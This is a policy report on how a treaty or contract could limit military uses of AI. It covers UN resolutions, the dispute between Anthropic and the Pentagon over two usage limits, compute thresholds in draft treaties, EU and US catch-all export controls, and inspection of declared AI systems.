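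In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems at every stage from design to disposal, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resolution covers intelligence and logistics as well as weapons, but it adds no test of its own for deciding whether a particular use is acceptable.

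The United States supported that resolution but not its successor, resolution 80/58. Governments and campaigners held informal exchanges under resolution 80/58 in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch presented its concerns about AI in armed conflict there, according to AI Catalog's *Human Rights Watch briefs UN on risks of AI*. The exchanges are at least a place to discuss targeting advice, which the CCW group's text leaves out.

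Governments have readily agreed to broad wording in these documents because they are not binding. The same governments that spent days in Geneva arguing over the words "can" and "to" accepted, with little objection, a description of AI that includes payroll software.

### Two named limits against "any lawful use"

Contracts are the only place where anyone has tried to enforce a limit on the military's use of general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an agreement worth up to $200 million that included Anthropic's usage policy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put language allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

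Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon use Claude for nearly all military work, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, but not for mass surveillance of Americans at home or to power fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop these two exceptions, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems.

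The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, and that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. The second argument is strong, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will be available. If the Pentagon and a supplier read "fully autonomous" differently, soldiers could have to wait while the supplier argues about the definition.

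The first argument leaves less to dispute, because a customer with no interest in a use loses little by giving it up. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also had a good reply to the argument that the law was protection enough. He pointed out that American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI could assemble these into a picture of almost anybody's life, and much of that might be legal because legislators never expected it. He objected to autonomy in weapons only for now, saying that today's models were not reliable enough.

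In practice, "any lawful use" is closer to a permitted purpose with no limits of its own than to a general-purpose criterion. It covers every use without listing any, but it excludes only what some other law forbids, and American law does not forbid autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior review of certain systems, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. The delegates of 1925 faced the same difficulty with gas exports.

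Anthropic's limits, by contrast, are a list with two entries, and like the CCW text, they leave out a program that recommends targets for an officer to approve. Their advantage is that they don't depend on Congress passing or keeping a law. An engineer can tell from the contract that a drone running on Claude may not choose and attack people on its own.

OpenAI tried to combine the two approaches in an agreement it announced on the day of the break with Anthropic. The company accepted all lawful uses, but the published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the restriction. That is a sensible protection, but the Pentagon policy in force at signing already allowed autonomous weapons after review.

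Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts, winning one early ruling and losing the other. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law on procurement security. The decisions concerned different legal powers and different stages of a case, so they did not directly contradict each other.

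The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier that says no, not whether Claude should guide a weapon. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore not give other companies a rule to follow, or give Anthropic control over how the Pentagon uses other companies' models. The two limits apply only to Claude, so an air force that wants a fully autonomous drone can build it with software from a supplier that never asked for those limits.

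## What would a general-purpose criterion for AI say?

Unlike Anthropic's two limits, a treaty clause could bind every army and supplier, but small choices of wording would determine what it failed to cover. The clause below is this report's own illustration, and no government has proposed it. It starts from the CWC and changes the parts that do not suit software.

### Which AI the clause covers

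A drafter could define the class in at least three ways:

- "AI models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations" would cover the largest language models but miss a small detector that finds tanks.
- "Weapons that can select and attack a target on their own" would cover the detector inside such a weapon, but not software that recommends targets to an officer.
- "Any AI system, whatever its method, size or maker" would cover all of these, along with the spellchecker in the officer's word processor.

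The widest wording is the best starting point. The CWC's class of toxic chemicals includes cleaning products, and later parts of the treaty narrow the scope. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chose a similarly wide definition for a draft treaty against AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks. They feared that a ban on machine learning alone would push developers towards other methods. They conceded that their definition might be too broad, and wanted to refine it to exclude "obviously-safe" software such as spellcheck and image recognition. An agreement on military AI could not exempt image recognition, because it is used to guide munitions.

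*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, and notes that the boundary moves with a system's tools and permissions. This is useful for the clause because a language model that can send orders poses different risks from one that can only answer questions.

The illustrative clause covers AI systems and trained models but not data. A trained model that somebody adapts for a new use is the closest AI counterpart to the CWC's precursors. If the clause also covered training data, a public collection of street photographs would fall under an arms-control treaty. Naming models also avoids an ambiguity in the EU's AI Act, whose military exemption mentions only systems and leaves it unclear whether models are exempt.

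### The default rule, and two models

A drafter who copied the Chemical Weapons Convention closely would write that no party may develop, keep or use an AI system except for a permitted purpose. This works for chemicals, but an army often wants AI for the same ability that makes it dangerous. The rule would forbid almost nothing if the permitted purposes included defence, and no army would accept it if they did not.

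One way around this is a purpose ban, which forbids any kind of AI for a few named ends. For illustration, these could be:

- attacking people whom no human being has chosen as targets;
- launching nuclear weapons without a human decision;
- watching a whole population in order to pick out people to detain or attack;
- disabling hospitals, water supplies or other services that civilians need to survive.

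The law of armed conflict already protects hospitals, so the last entry would outlaw few new attacks. But it would apply to the software before anyone used it, as the CWC applies to stockpiled gas. Like any list, this ban would not cover new hostile purposes, but it would be clear. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that a weapons ban is more likely to work if it is narrow and clearly defines what it permits, according to a summary of her work by CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank.

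The other model sets common duties. Everyone who uses AI, including armed forces, must write down its purpose, test it for that purpose, make sure someone can stop it, keep records and investigate serious harm. Military users may depart from a duty only where the treaty lists the departure and they justify it. This is closer to the CWC's structure, because the rule applies automatically and exceptions must be justified. But the model bans no uses, so an army could document and test a system for killing prisoners, and only other law would stop it.

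An agreement on military AI could combine these models by applying common duties to everything it covers and banning a few purposes outright. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends a similar structure for a general AI treaty, with a wide scope and specific obligations on issues where states already converge.

### Permitted purposes and permitted departures

Even a short purpose ban needs an exception for protection. An air force may have to build a forbidden drone to learn how to shoot it down. The wording could be:

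- "for defence", which would let through almost any weapon, since most governments call their armies defensive;
- "for protective purposes", which would let through a working copy of an enemy's system, the problem that American biodefence projects raised;
- "for testing protection against a system that this agreement forbids, at a declared site and without live weapons", which would allow the test but not a deployed copy.

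Scher and colleagues leave exceptions to a technical body. It could authorise training for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, even when the training exceeds the treaty's ordinary limit. The United States and China could each veto its decisions. The body could update exceptions as the technology changes, and users would not decide whether their own activities qualify. But smaller countries would depend on the two governments with the most advanced AI industries.

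When an agreement sets common duties, its list of allowed departures serves the same function as a list of permitted purposes. An exception "where operations require it" would let a commander skip testing altogether. If the exception covered "any duty to publish", tests would still be required, but the military could hide failures from everyone. A narrower wording would let a navy keep test results from the public as long as inspectors with security clearance could read them.

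### "Exclusively", "primarily" and "foreseeable"

Both models also need words that connect a system to its purpose. For example, a company might train software to recognise vehicles, then sell it to 60 towns for counting traffic and to one army for finding targets.

| Wording | If it appears in a ban | If it appears in a military exemption |
|---|---|---|
| "exclusively for" | The ban misses the software, because it also counts traffic | The software stays under the rules, for the same reason |
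| "primarily for" | The result depends on whether lawyers count customers, revenue or design effort | The same dispute arises |
| "intended or reasonably foreseeable" | The ban covers it, along with much ordinary software | The exemption covers almost anything an army might buy |

"Exclusively" therefore weakens a ban but tightens an exemption. The 1899 gas declaration weakened its ban with the words "sole object", while the AI Act uses "exclusively" in its exemption. "Primarily" is hard to measure in both bans and exemptions. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits "designed primarily" for AI, but add that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it. Without that addition, a chip-maker could avoid the definition by advertising its product for video games.

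The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has a better formula. It covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a supplier cannot escape it by adding a harmless feature.

*The LLM Mirage* recommends regulating AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects. This would stop a supplier from ignoring what a customer obviously plans to do. A ban based on foreseeability would go too far, because military use of almost any capable language model is foreseeable, and publishing one might become illegal. Foreseeability suits duties better, since a developer can test for a foreseeable misuse without giving up the product. The illustration uses "as one of its functions" for the ban and "reasonably foreseeable" for the duties.

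### What could replace type and quantity

Comparing several features of a system with its stated purpose, and asking for an explanation when one does not fit, is better than relying on a single measure such as quantity or computing power. Simply copying "types and quantities" from the Chemical Weapons Convention would leave governments arguing about what a quantity of software is. A limit on computing power alone would be clear but would not cover small targeting models.

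Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to a quantity, and the draft treaties on advanced AI rely on it heavily. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), an OpenAI employee, considers it the most promising input for telling civilian from military projects. But computers set aside for climate modelling can also run simulations for military planning.

Tested capabilities are closer to what matters, but harder to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) warns that rewording a test can significantly change a model's results. It also reports Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

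General-purpose AI models also acquire skills that nobody set out to give them. The CWC has a rule for a similar problem in chemical plants. A plant that unavoidably makes a restricted chemical as a by-product does not count as a weapons facility if the chemical is no more than 3% of its output and the plant is open to inspection. This kind of limit is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can say what percentage of the model a skill such as planning an ambush makes up.

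Training data can reveal whether a system is civilian or military. For example, thousands of labelled howitzers in a detector's training data would be inconsistent with a claim that it is for weeding. Scholefield and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure the amount and quality of data, and Hickey rates data as a poor guide to whether a project is civilian or military. Hickey's rating is probably right for language models, which train on enormous mixtures of text, but it is too pessimistic for small detectors, because their labels name the objects they look for.

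The number of machines that have the software installed is more informative than the number of copies of its files, which means little. A ministry that says it is testing a defence against drone swarms might need the software in 20 drones. If it has installed the software in 2,000, it would need to explain why.

Permissions are the most useful measure for military AI. They determine whether a system may only read, or may also recommend, send orders or fire. A system that plans supplies, for example, does not need permission to release a weapon. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 includes a similar request that states ensure an autonomous weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. However, an operator may be able to change a permission in seconds, so an inspector would learn only what the system was allowed to do that day.

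### How draft treaties on advanced AI use computing power

Developers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two legal thresholds based on this measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. The paper observes that such rules set requirements for developers as models improve but don't do much to define who may obtain the models. Access is at least as important in a military agreement.

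Proposed treaties generally set lower limits. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ FLOP to the 10²⁵ favoured by the campaign group PauseAI, a 10,000-fold difference. Two drafts have full treaty texts that deal with military projects, one by Miotti and Wasil in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (2023) and the other by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the original numbers.

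| Draft | Oversight begins above | Ban begins above | Military projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Same limits as civilian ones |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, 10²³ for further training of existing ones | Same limits, with adapted inspections |

Neither draft has a military exemption. Miotti and Wasil expressly prohibit the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of systems above the higher threshold. They separately ban human-level AI and other highly dangerous systems for both civilian and military users, so a developer could not avoid prohibition by finding a way to train such a system below the threshold.

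Scher and colleagues' treaty also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove the developer's intent. The CWC's type-and-quantity test works in a similar way when a government holds far more sarin than it needs to test masks.

This approach suits superintelligence, because the largest training runs are the most likely route to it, but it does not suit targeting software. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold where their oversight begins. MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a single home computer would need roughly one to three years of nonstop training to reach that threshold. Someone could train a small detector on such a computer and stay far below it.

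*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes limits on computing power for military AI only. Its hypothesis is that computing power is more closely related to risk in military AI than in civilian AI. That might be true of a large model that helps to plan campaigns, but small detectors are strong evidence against it as a general rule.

Fixed thresholds also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could use about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP four years earlier. Their treaty would restrict research to slow this decline, which is far more intrusive than most military agreements.

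Small clusters are also hard to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but Scher and colleagues want every cluster above 16 monitored. Sales records and informants could help find smaller clusters, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips becomes intractable as the threshold falls.

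### Would an effects threshold help?

A drafter could also limit the clause to serious harm. The 1977 convention on environmental modification, which FAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* reproduces, forbids states from turning natural processes such as the weather into weapons against one another. According to the ICRC (2026), the ban applies only if the use is hostile, causes destruction, damage or injury to another member state, and has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects.

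The negotiators defined these adjectives. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months, or about a season, and "severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets. The adjectives are joined by "or", so an effect needs to meet only one of them. If an army deliberately caused a storm that flooded a single valley for a day, the flood could qualify as severe even though it was neither widespread nor long-lasting.

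A matching AI clause would ban "hostile use of AI with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects on another party". It would cover an AI-run attack that shut down hospitals across a region, but not the use of AI for payroll. It could miss a program that recommends targets one at a time if lawyers assessed each strike separately, so the clause would have to count the expected effects of the whole deployment. It also would not cover a government's use of AI against its own people or an attack on a country outside the agreement.

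UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* describes efforts to clarify or remove the treaty's restrictive wording. An AI agreement could avoid some of that dispute by using an effects threshold to decide which systems need closer inspection, not which uses are lawful. A mistake about the threshold would then lead to a missed inspection but would not make an attack legal.

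### The security clause

A security clause can exempt systems or merely protect secrets. Possible wordings are:

- "This agreement does not apply to national security", which would let out most of the AI that the clause is for.
- "Nothing prevents a party from taking action it considers necessary for its essential security", which would leave a tribunal to check little more than good faith and plausibility.
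- "A party may protect secrets during an inspection if it gives reasons and offers other evidence", which would let a party hide information but not remove a system from the rules.

Scher and colleagues chose something like the last approach. Sensitive data centres, including those of armies and intelligence agencies, could use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. If the available checks could not provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The state that wanted secrecy would therefore bear the consequences. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find the special treatment unfair. An army also seems very unlikely to switch off its computers during a war because the checks did not satisfy an inspector.

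Secret departures cause a further problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence partly because many defence rules are unpublished, and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. The illustrative clause therefore requires every government to publish the number and type of its departures, even if it keeps the details secret.

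A treaty could instead have no security exception and let members leave. Miotti and Wasil would let a country withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, provided it describes the events and waits six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, based partly on the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a frontier data centre. Withdrawal has an advantage over a quiet exemption because other countries can see it and respond. But a waiting period of several months suits agreements about large computers. An army that already has the software might need only an afternoon to change its permissions, and a country under attack would be unlikely to wait four months to do so.

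### Examples that do not limit the rule

An annex of examples would help officials understand what the clause means in practice. If the treaty covered only "the systems listed in the annex", it would not cover any new system. "AI systems, including those in the annex" is better, though a lawyer could argue that it covers only systems similar to the examples.

The environmental convention's negotiators gave examples such as earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in ocean currents, and recorded that the list was not exhaustive and that a missing phenomenon could still fall under the ban. They also agreed that hostile use producing any of the listed phenomena could reasonably be expected to meet the effects threshold. Each example therefore creates a presumption that the threshold is met, which leaves an accuser less to argue. But the negotiators put these points in "understandings" that are part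 of the negotiating record, not the convention. An AI treaty should state in its own text that its examples do not limit its scope.

The annex should describe uses and permissions, not products. "A drone that recognises people and has permission to attack them" would still be a good example after the drone's maker went out of business.

### The illustrative clause

Put together, the chosen wordings read:

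> 1. This agreement covers every AI system and trained model, whatever its method, size or maker.
> 2. No party shall make, keep, transfer or use an AI system that has a purpose in List A as one of its functions, except to test protection against such a system at a declared site and without live weapons.
> 3. Everyone who uses an AI system, including the armed forces, shall record its purpose, test it for that purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, ensure that a person can stop it, keep records and investigate serious harm.
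> 4. Armed forces may depart from paragraph 3 only as List B allows, for a stated reason and a limited time. Each party shall publish the number and type of its departures.
> 5. A claim about a system's purpose counts only if its capabilities, training, number of installations and permissions fit that purpose.
> 6. A party may protect secrets during an inspection if it gives reasons and offers other evidence of compliance.
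> 7. The examples in the annex do not limit this agreement.

Paragraph 2 bans the four purposes in List A, and paragraphs 3 and 4 contain the common duties. List B might let armed forces use their own security-cleared testers instead of civilian ones, or keep records in a classified archive.

### Four cases

#### A language model that summarises intelligence

Hickey points out that a language model built for customer support could also do intelligence analysis. Suppose an army uses one to condense 3,000 intercepted messages into two pages each morning. The purpose ban allows this, but it would forbid the army from feeding the same model a whole city's phone calls and asking for a list of people to arrest.

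The common duties are more useful here. The army would have to test how often the model invents or omits facts, and keep the original messages so that an analyst could check them. It could classify the messages under List B but would still have to run the test.

It is unclear whether the clause applies when a model's summary calls a man a "probable commander" and an officer orders a strike on him. The officer chose the target, so the ban seems not to apply. But if the officer knew only what the model had written, the model's output largely determined the choice.

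#### A target-recognition system

The purpose ban does not cover a detector that marks tanks on a screen for a gunner, but it does cover the same detector if the army lets it fire at people whom nobody has chosen. The detector's training and computing power may be identical in both cases, so paragraph 5 depends almost entirely on what the detector is allowed to do.

Permission to fire at tanks is harder to classify, because a tank usually has a crew. List A forbids attacks on people, but an army would say that it was attacking a vehicle. The four purposes as written do not resolve this. A drafter could do so by naming the target that the software recognises, as the ICRC's proposal on target profiles does.

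Under the common duties, the army would have to test the detector on military vehicles in realistic weather and investigate mistaken strikes. Its records might show that a gunner had approved all 500 suggestions. An investigator would have good reason to doubt that the gunner was deciding anything, but the clause sets no minimum number of refusals.

#### Supply planning

Software that plans deliveries for a shop can also plan them for an army, as Hickey also notes. The purpose ban does not cover a program that sends fuel and tyres to the front. The common duties do apply to it, and the army would have little reason to depart from them, except to keep the locations of its depots secret. The greater risk is pointless paperwork, which an effects threshold could limit by reserving close inspection for planning software whose failure might leave a hospital without medicine or a brigade without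 food.

The answer is less clear when the program delivers ammunition to a weapon that List A forbids. The environmental convention bans assisting a violation as well as committing one. An AI treaty that did the same might cover a planning program built for the forbidden weapon, but it could also cover every lorry schedule in an army that owned such a weapon. The illustrative clause does not mention assistance, so it probably covers neither.

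#### A tool that finds software flaws

SIPRI calls vulnerability scanners "dual-intent" tools because organisations use them to test their own defences and attackers can use them to break in. The 2023 US executive order quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* treated the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities as one of the dangers that made a large AI model dual-use.

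A bank and a military cyber unit might run the same tool with the same training. Their permissions would differ, since the bank's copy needs access only to the bank's network and does not need to exploit flaws elsewhere. The purpose ban would forbid the unit from using its copy to disable a hospital, but not from using it to spy on the hospital, because List A does not include spying on particular institutions. Under the common duties, both users would have to define which networks the tool may enter and be able to stop it if it enters any others.

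Neither model specifies what the unit must do with a flaw it finds. A drafter could add a duty to tell the software's maker, with an exception that lets armed forces wait, say, 90 days. Without that duty, a government could keep the flaw secret for years before deciding whether to use it against an enemy radar or a city's water supply. During that time the flaw might have no settled purpose, and inspectors would have nothing under paragraph 5 to compare it with.

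## How could anyone tell what an AI system is for?

Under the illustrative clause, a government's claim about a system counts only if the system's capabilities, training, installations and permissions fit it. Someone would have to gather the evidence, often from a defence ministry that would prefer to keep it secret. Chemical weapons inspectors meet the same reluctance, but a poison gas programme leaves more evidence.

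### Evidence in a factory

In the 1980s, Libya built a factory at Rabta, south of Tripoli, and said it would make medicines. A West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, supplied it while pretending the equipment was for a project in Hong Kong. The United States accused Libya of making poison gas there. Libya gave up its secret weapons programmes in 2003 and then declared more than 20 tonnes of mustard agent.

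In a plant like this, inspectors can start with the stocks. Full cylinders of phosgene next to a filling line for shells would be hard to explain. The plant's design can help too. Making sarin involves hydrogen fluoride, which corrodes ordinary steel, so the reactors need expensive corrosion-resistant alloys. Purity matters because a weapon may have to last for years in storage. Much of Iraq's sarin was so impure that it decayed within weeks or months. Workers who handle nerve agents also need sealed suits, filtered air and antidotes.

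Any of these clues can mislead. Companies that make harmless fluorine compounds buy the same alloys, and pesticide workers need some of the same antidotes. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan, after officials cited a soil sample that they said contained an ingredient of VX. The factory made medicines, and outside investigators never found convincing evidence that it had made anything for weapons. Even the building at Rabta was not proof of what the plant was for, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention later let Libya convert it to make medicines.

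Software leaves much less evidence and is easy to copy. A ready-made YOLO model already recognises both people and vehicles, so an operator can switch a search from lost hikers to lorries by changing one setting, and change it back before an inspector arrives. Drones, explosive charges and trained crews are harder to hide.

### How export officials judge purpose

Export officials have judged the purpose of unlisted goods for more than 30 years. Germany tightened its export law after the Rabta scandal, and in the early 1990s Germany and the United States began to require licences for some unlisted goods. These rules, called catch-all controls, apply when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or the government warns of one.

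The European Union (2021) put its version in Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821. Suppose a Spanish company wants to sell image-recognition software to a drone maker in a country under an arms embargo. The rule works in this order:

1. The company checks whether it is exporting anything. It is, even if the customer only downloads the software.
2. It looks for the software on the EU's list of controlled items. If the software is there, the company needs a licence.
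3. If the software is unlisted, the company still needs a licence once the Spanish authorities tell it that the software is or may be intended, even partly, for military use in that country. For uses connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that carry them, this applies to any destination.
4. If the authorities say nothing but the company knows of such a use, it must tell them. They then decide whether it needs a licence.
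5. If the company only has grounds for suspicion, its duty depends on national law, because each member state chooses whether suspicion is enough.

The EU defines military use narrowly, as building an item into military equipment or using certain tools or materials to make or maintain such equipment. A detector inside an armed drone fits this definition, but software that recommends targets to an intelligence officer may not, because nobody builds it into a weapon. If the buyer's country is under no arms embargo, ordinary military use does not normally trigger the control.

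An application for an individual licence normally needs an end-use statement, which describes what the buyer will do with the goods. The authorities weigh it along with the risk that somebody will divert the goods. They must also check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale and, if one has, consult that state before deciding. This makes it harder for a buyer to try one country after another.

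The American counterpart is *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the goods are meant, even partly, for a military use or user in certain countries. The official definition of "knowledge", which NYU's compliance blog reproduces, includes awareness of a "high probability" that this is so, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to seek conclusive proof.

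BIS can also notify one company privately, or every company publicly, that a sale needs a licence. An official may give the notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. A company that receives no notice may still need a licence. BIS publishes lists of military users but warns that they are incomplete for the countries concerned, so a company has to judge for itself whether an unlisted buyer is a military user.

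| | EU, Article 4 | US rule for China | US rule for Russia and Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Any unlisted dual-use item | Only goods in a special annex | Any item under US export rules |
| Military uses | Building items into military equipment, or helping to make or maintain it | These, plus anything that helps to operate military equipment | Same as for China |
| Does a military buyer trigger the rule? | Not by itself | Yes, and so do police and intelligence agencies | Same as for China |
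| Likely answer | Depends on the case | Presumed refusal | Refusal, except for some food and medicine |

The American definition of a military user includes the national police, which helps with AI because a supplier does not have to work out whether soldiers or police will end up with the software. But the rule for China still depends on a list of goods. A separate American rule, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers any item under US export rules if its intended use is military intelligence, in China as well as Russia.

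### Warning signs

An exporter cannot directly know what its customer intends, so BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists 29 "red flags". One is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Another, which closely resembles the type-and-quantity test, is a customer that orders enough parts to service a hundred pieces of military equipment when the seller knows that the customer's country has only two.

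A seller that sees no red flags can generally believe what the buyer tells it. If it sees one, it has to ask questions. If the answers leave it worried, it must either drop the sale or put the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. It also must not tell its sales staff to avoid the subject, which BIS calls self-blinding.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds more specific signs for AI chips, such as a customer that cannot confirm its data centre has enough electricity and cooling for them, or one that uses a home address for an order far too big for one person. BIS recommends checking whether a company was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began, visiting its data centre, and giving extra scrutiny to sites with 10 megawatts or more, enough for several thousand high-end chips. These checks are good at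 exposing a front company but less useful for a genuine data centre with paying customers, because the electricity supply is the same whether a customer is training a translation model or a targeting model.

### How well do these controls work?

Nobody can count the sales that a catch-all control prevented, so most of the public evidence concerns failures. The American rule for Russia covers any item under US export rules, yet investigators keep finding Western chips in Russian missiles and drones. Many of the chips pass through resellers in other countries, and a reseller can sign an end-use statement as easily as an honest customer. Customs officers found a list useful even with a rule that covers almost everything, and the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan now publish a joint list of the goods that Russia's arms makers most want.

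In the best-known AI chip case, which is unresolved, investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of routing Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

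The case has also become political. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after the lawyer intervened. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reported that the case had exposed divisions in the Trump administration. No charges are public, so the case does not yet prove that anyone broke the rules. But two years is a long time to spend tracing large, expensive machines, and nobody has had to prove what their users computed on them.

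*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes purchases by universities under American restrictions. The purchases suggest that even buyers named in restrictions can get the hardware. They don't by themselves show a military purpose, since a university might use the same chips for weather research.

The most serious gap was in the meaning of "export". In 2009, BIS concluded that its rules did not cover renting out computing power over the internet, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. In May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that supplying chips to such a data centre might need a licence if the supplier knew that a model belonging to one of the data centre's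 customers was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The supplier therefore had to know how the data centre's customer intended to use a model that did not exist yet.

In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced most of that guesswork with two facts that are easier to check. The supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

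The new rule is easier to enforce because a customer's headquarters is usually documented, but it mostly does not depend on what the chips are used for. It covers a Chinese hospital group that rents 1,000 chips to read X-rays. A Chinese arms company that rents 50 to train a drone detector falls below the threshold, though the older military rules may still apply. The only exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. A data centre would need some way to confirm that the shop's chips were not training something else at other times.

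BIS took a similar approach in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling certain chips to China. Under the rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). Because this limit depends on American sales rather than the Chinese buyer's needs, it cannot show that an order is too big for its stated purpose.

An AI agreement should copy one idea from the November rule. If a data centre begins to serve restricted customers above the threshold after it has received the chips, that change needs a licence, even if the data centre's owner took no part in the original sale. A treaty could likewise require an army to record and justify each new use of a model.

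Redrafting cannot remove some of export control's limits. Thea Kendler, a former BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that "the onus is now on companies" to watch who uses their technology and why. That works only when a company supplies the technology, and a defence ministry that trains its own model exports nothing. American rules also generally exclude software that its developer has published openly, and anyone who downloads a free detector has no supplier to ask how it will be used. The November rule also removed a category for the trained contents of AI models, which the government had never enforced.

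### Forty drones and 4,000 licences

Suppose a defence ministry declares that a vision model is for search and rescue. The model finds people in aerial images, and the ministry has 40 drones to carry it. A few months later, the ministry buys 4,000 licences for the model from a foreign supplier and retrains it on the outlines of vehicles.

The declaration proves little, but inspectors can compare it with later facts. Forty drones are a believable number for a national rescue service, but the same drones could be used to find soldiers as well as lost hikers.

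The 4,000 licences amount to 100 for every drone. If the ministry needs a licence and a spare for each drone and each ground station, that takes 160. If 300 volunteers also search the video on their own laptops, the total rises to 460, which leaves 3,540 unexplained. Perhaps the supplier offered a bulk discount, or the ministry plans to equip every fire brigade in the country. If it is planning that expansion, it should have a budget, orders for more drones and pilots in training.

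The supplier's activation records would help explain the large order. The discount is a plausible reason for it if nobody has ever switched on the other 3,540 copies, but not if the ministry has installed them on cheap drones that carry explosives and make one-way flights. Even a small order would not have cleared the ministry of suspicion, because it could have bought 40 licences and copied the software without paying, or used a free model whose copies nobody counts.

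Retraining the model on vehicle outlines could fit the declared rescue use, since rescuers search for cars in floods and snowdrifts. Inspectors would need to see the training pictures to judge. If 19,000 out of 20,000 show tanks and howitzers in infrared, the ministry has trained the model for something besides rescue. Even then, inspectors couldn't tell from the pictures whether the army wants to count the tanks, avoid them or attack them, because the training pictures are the same in all three cases.

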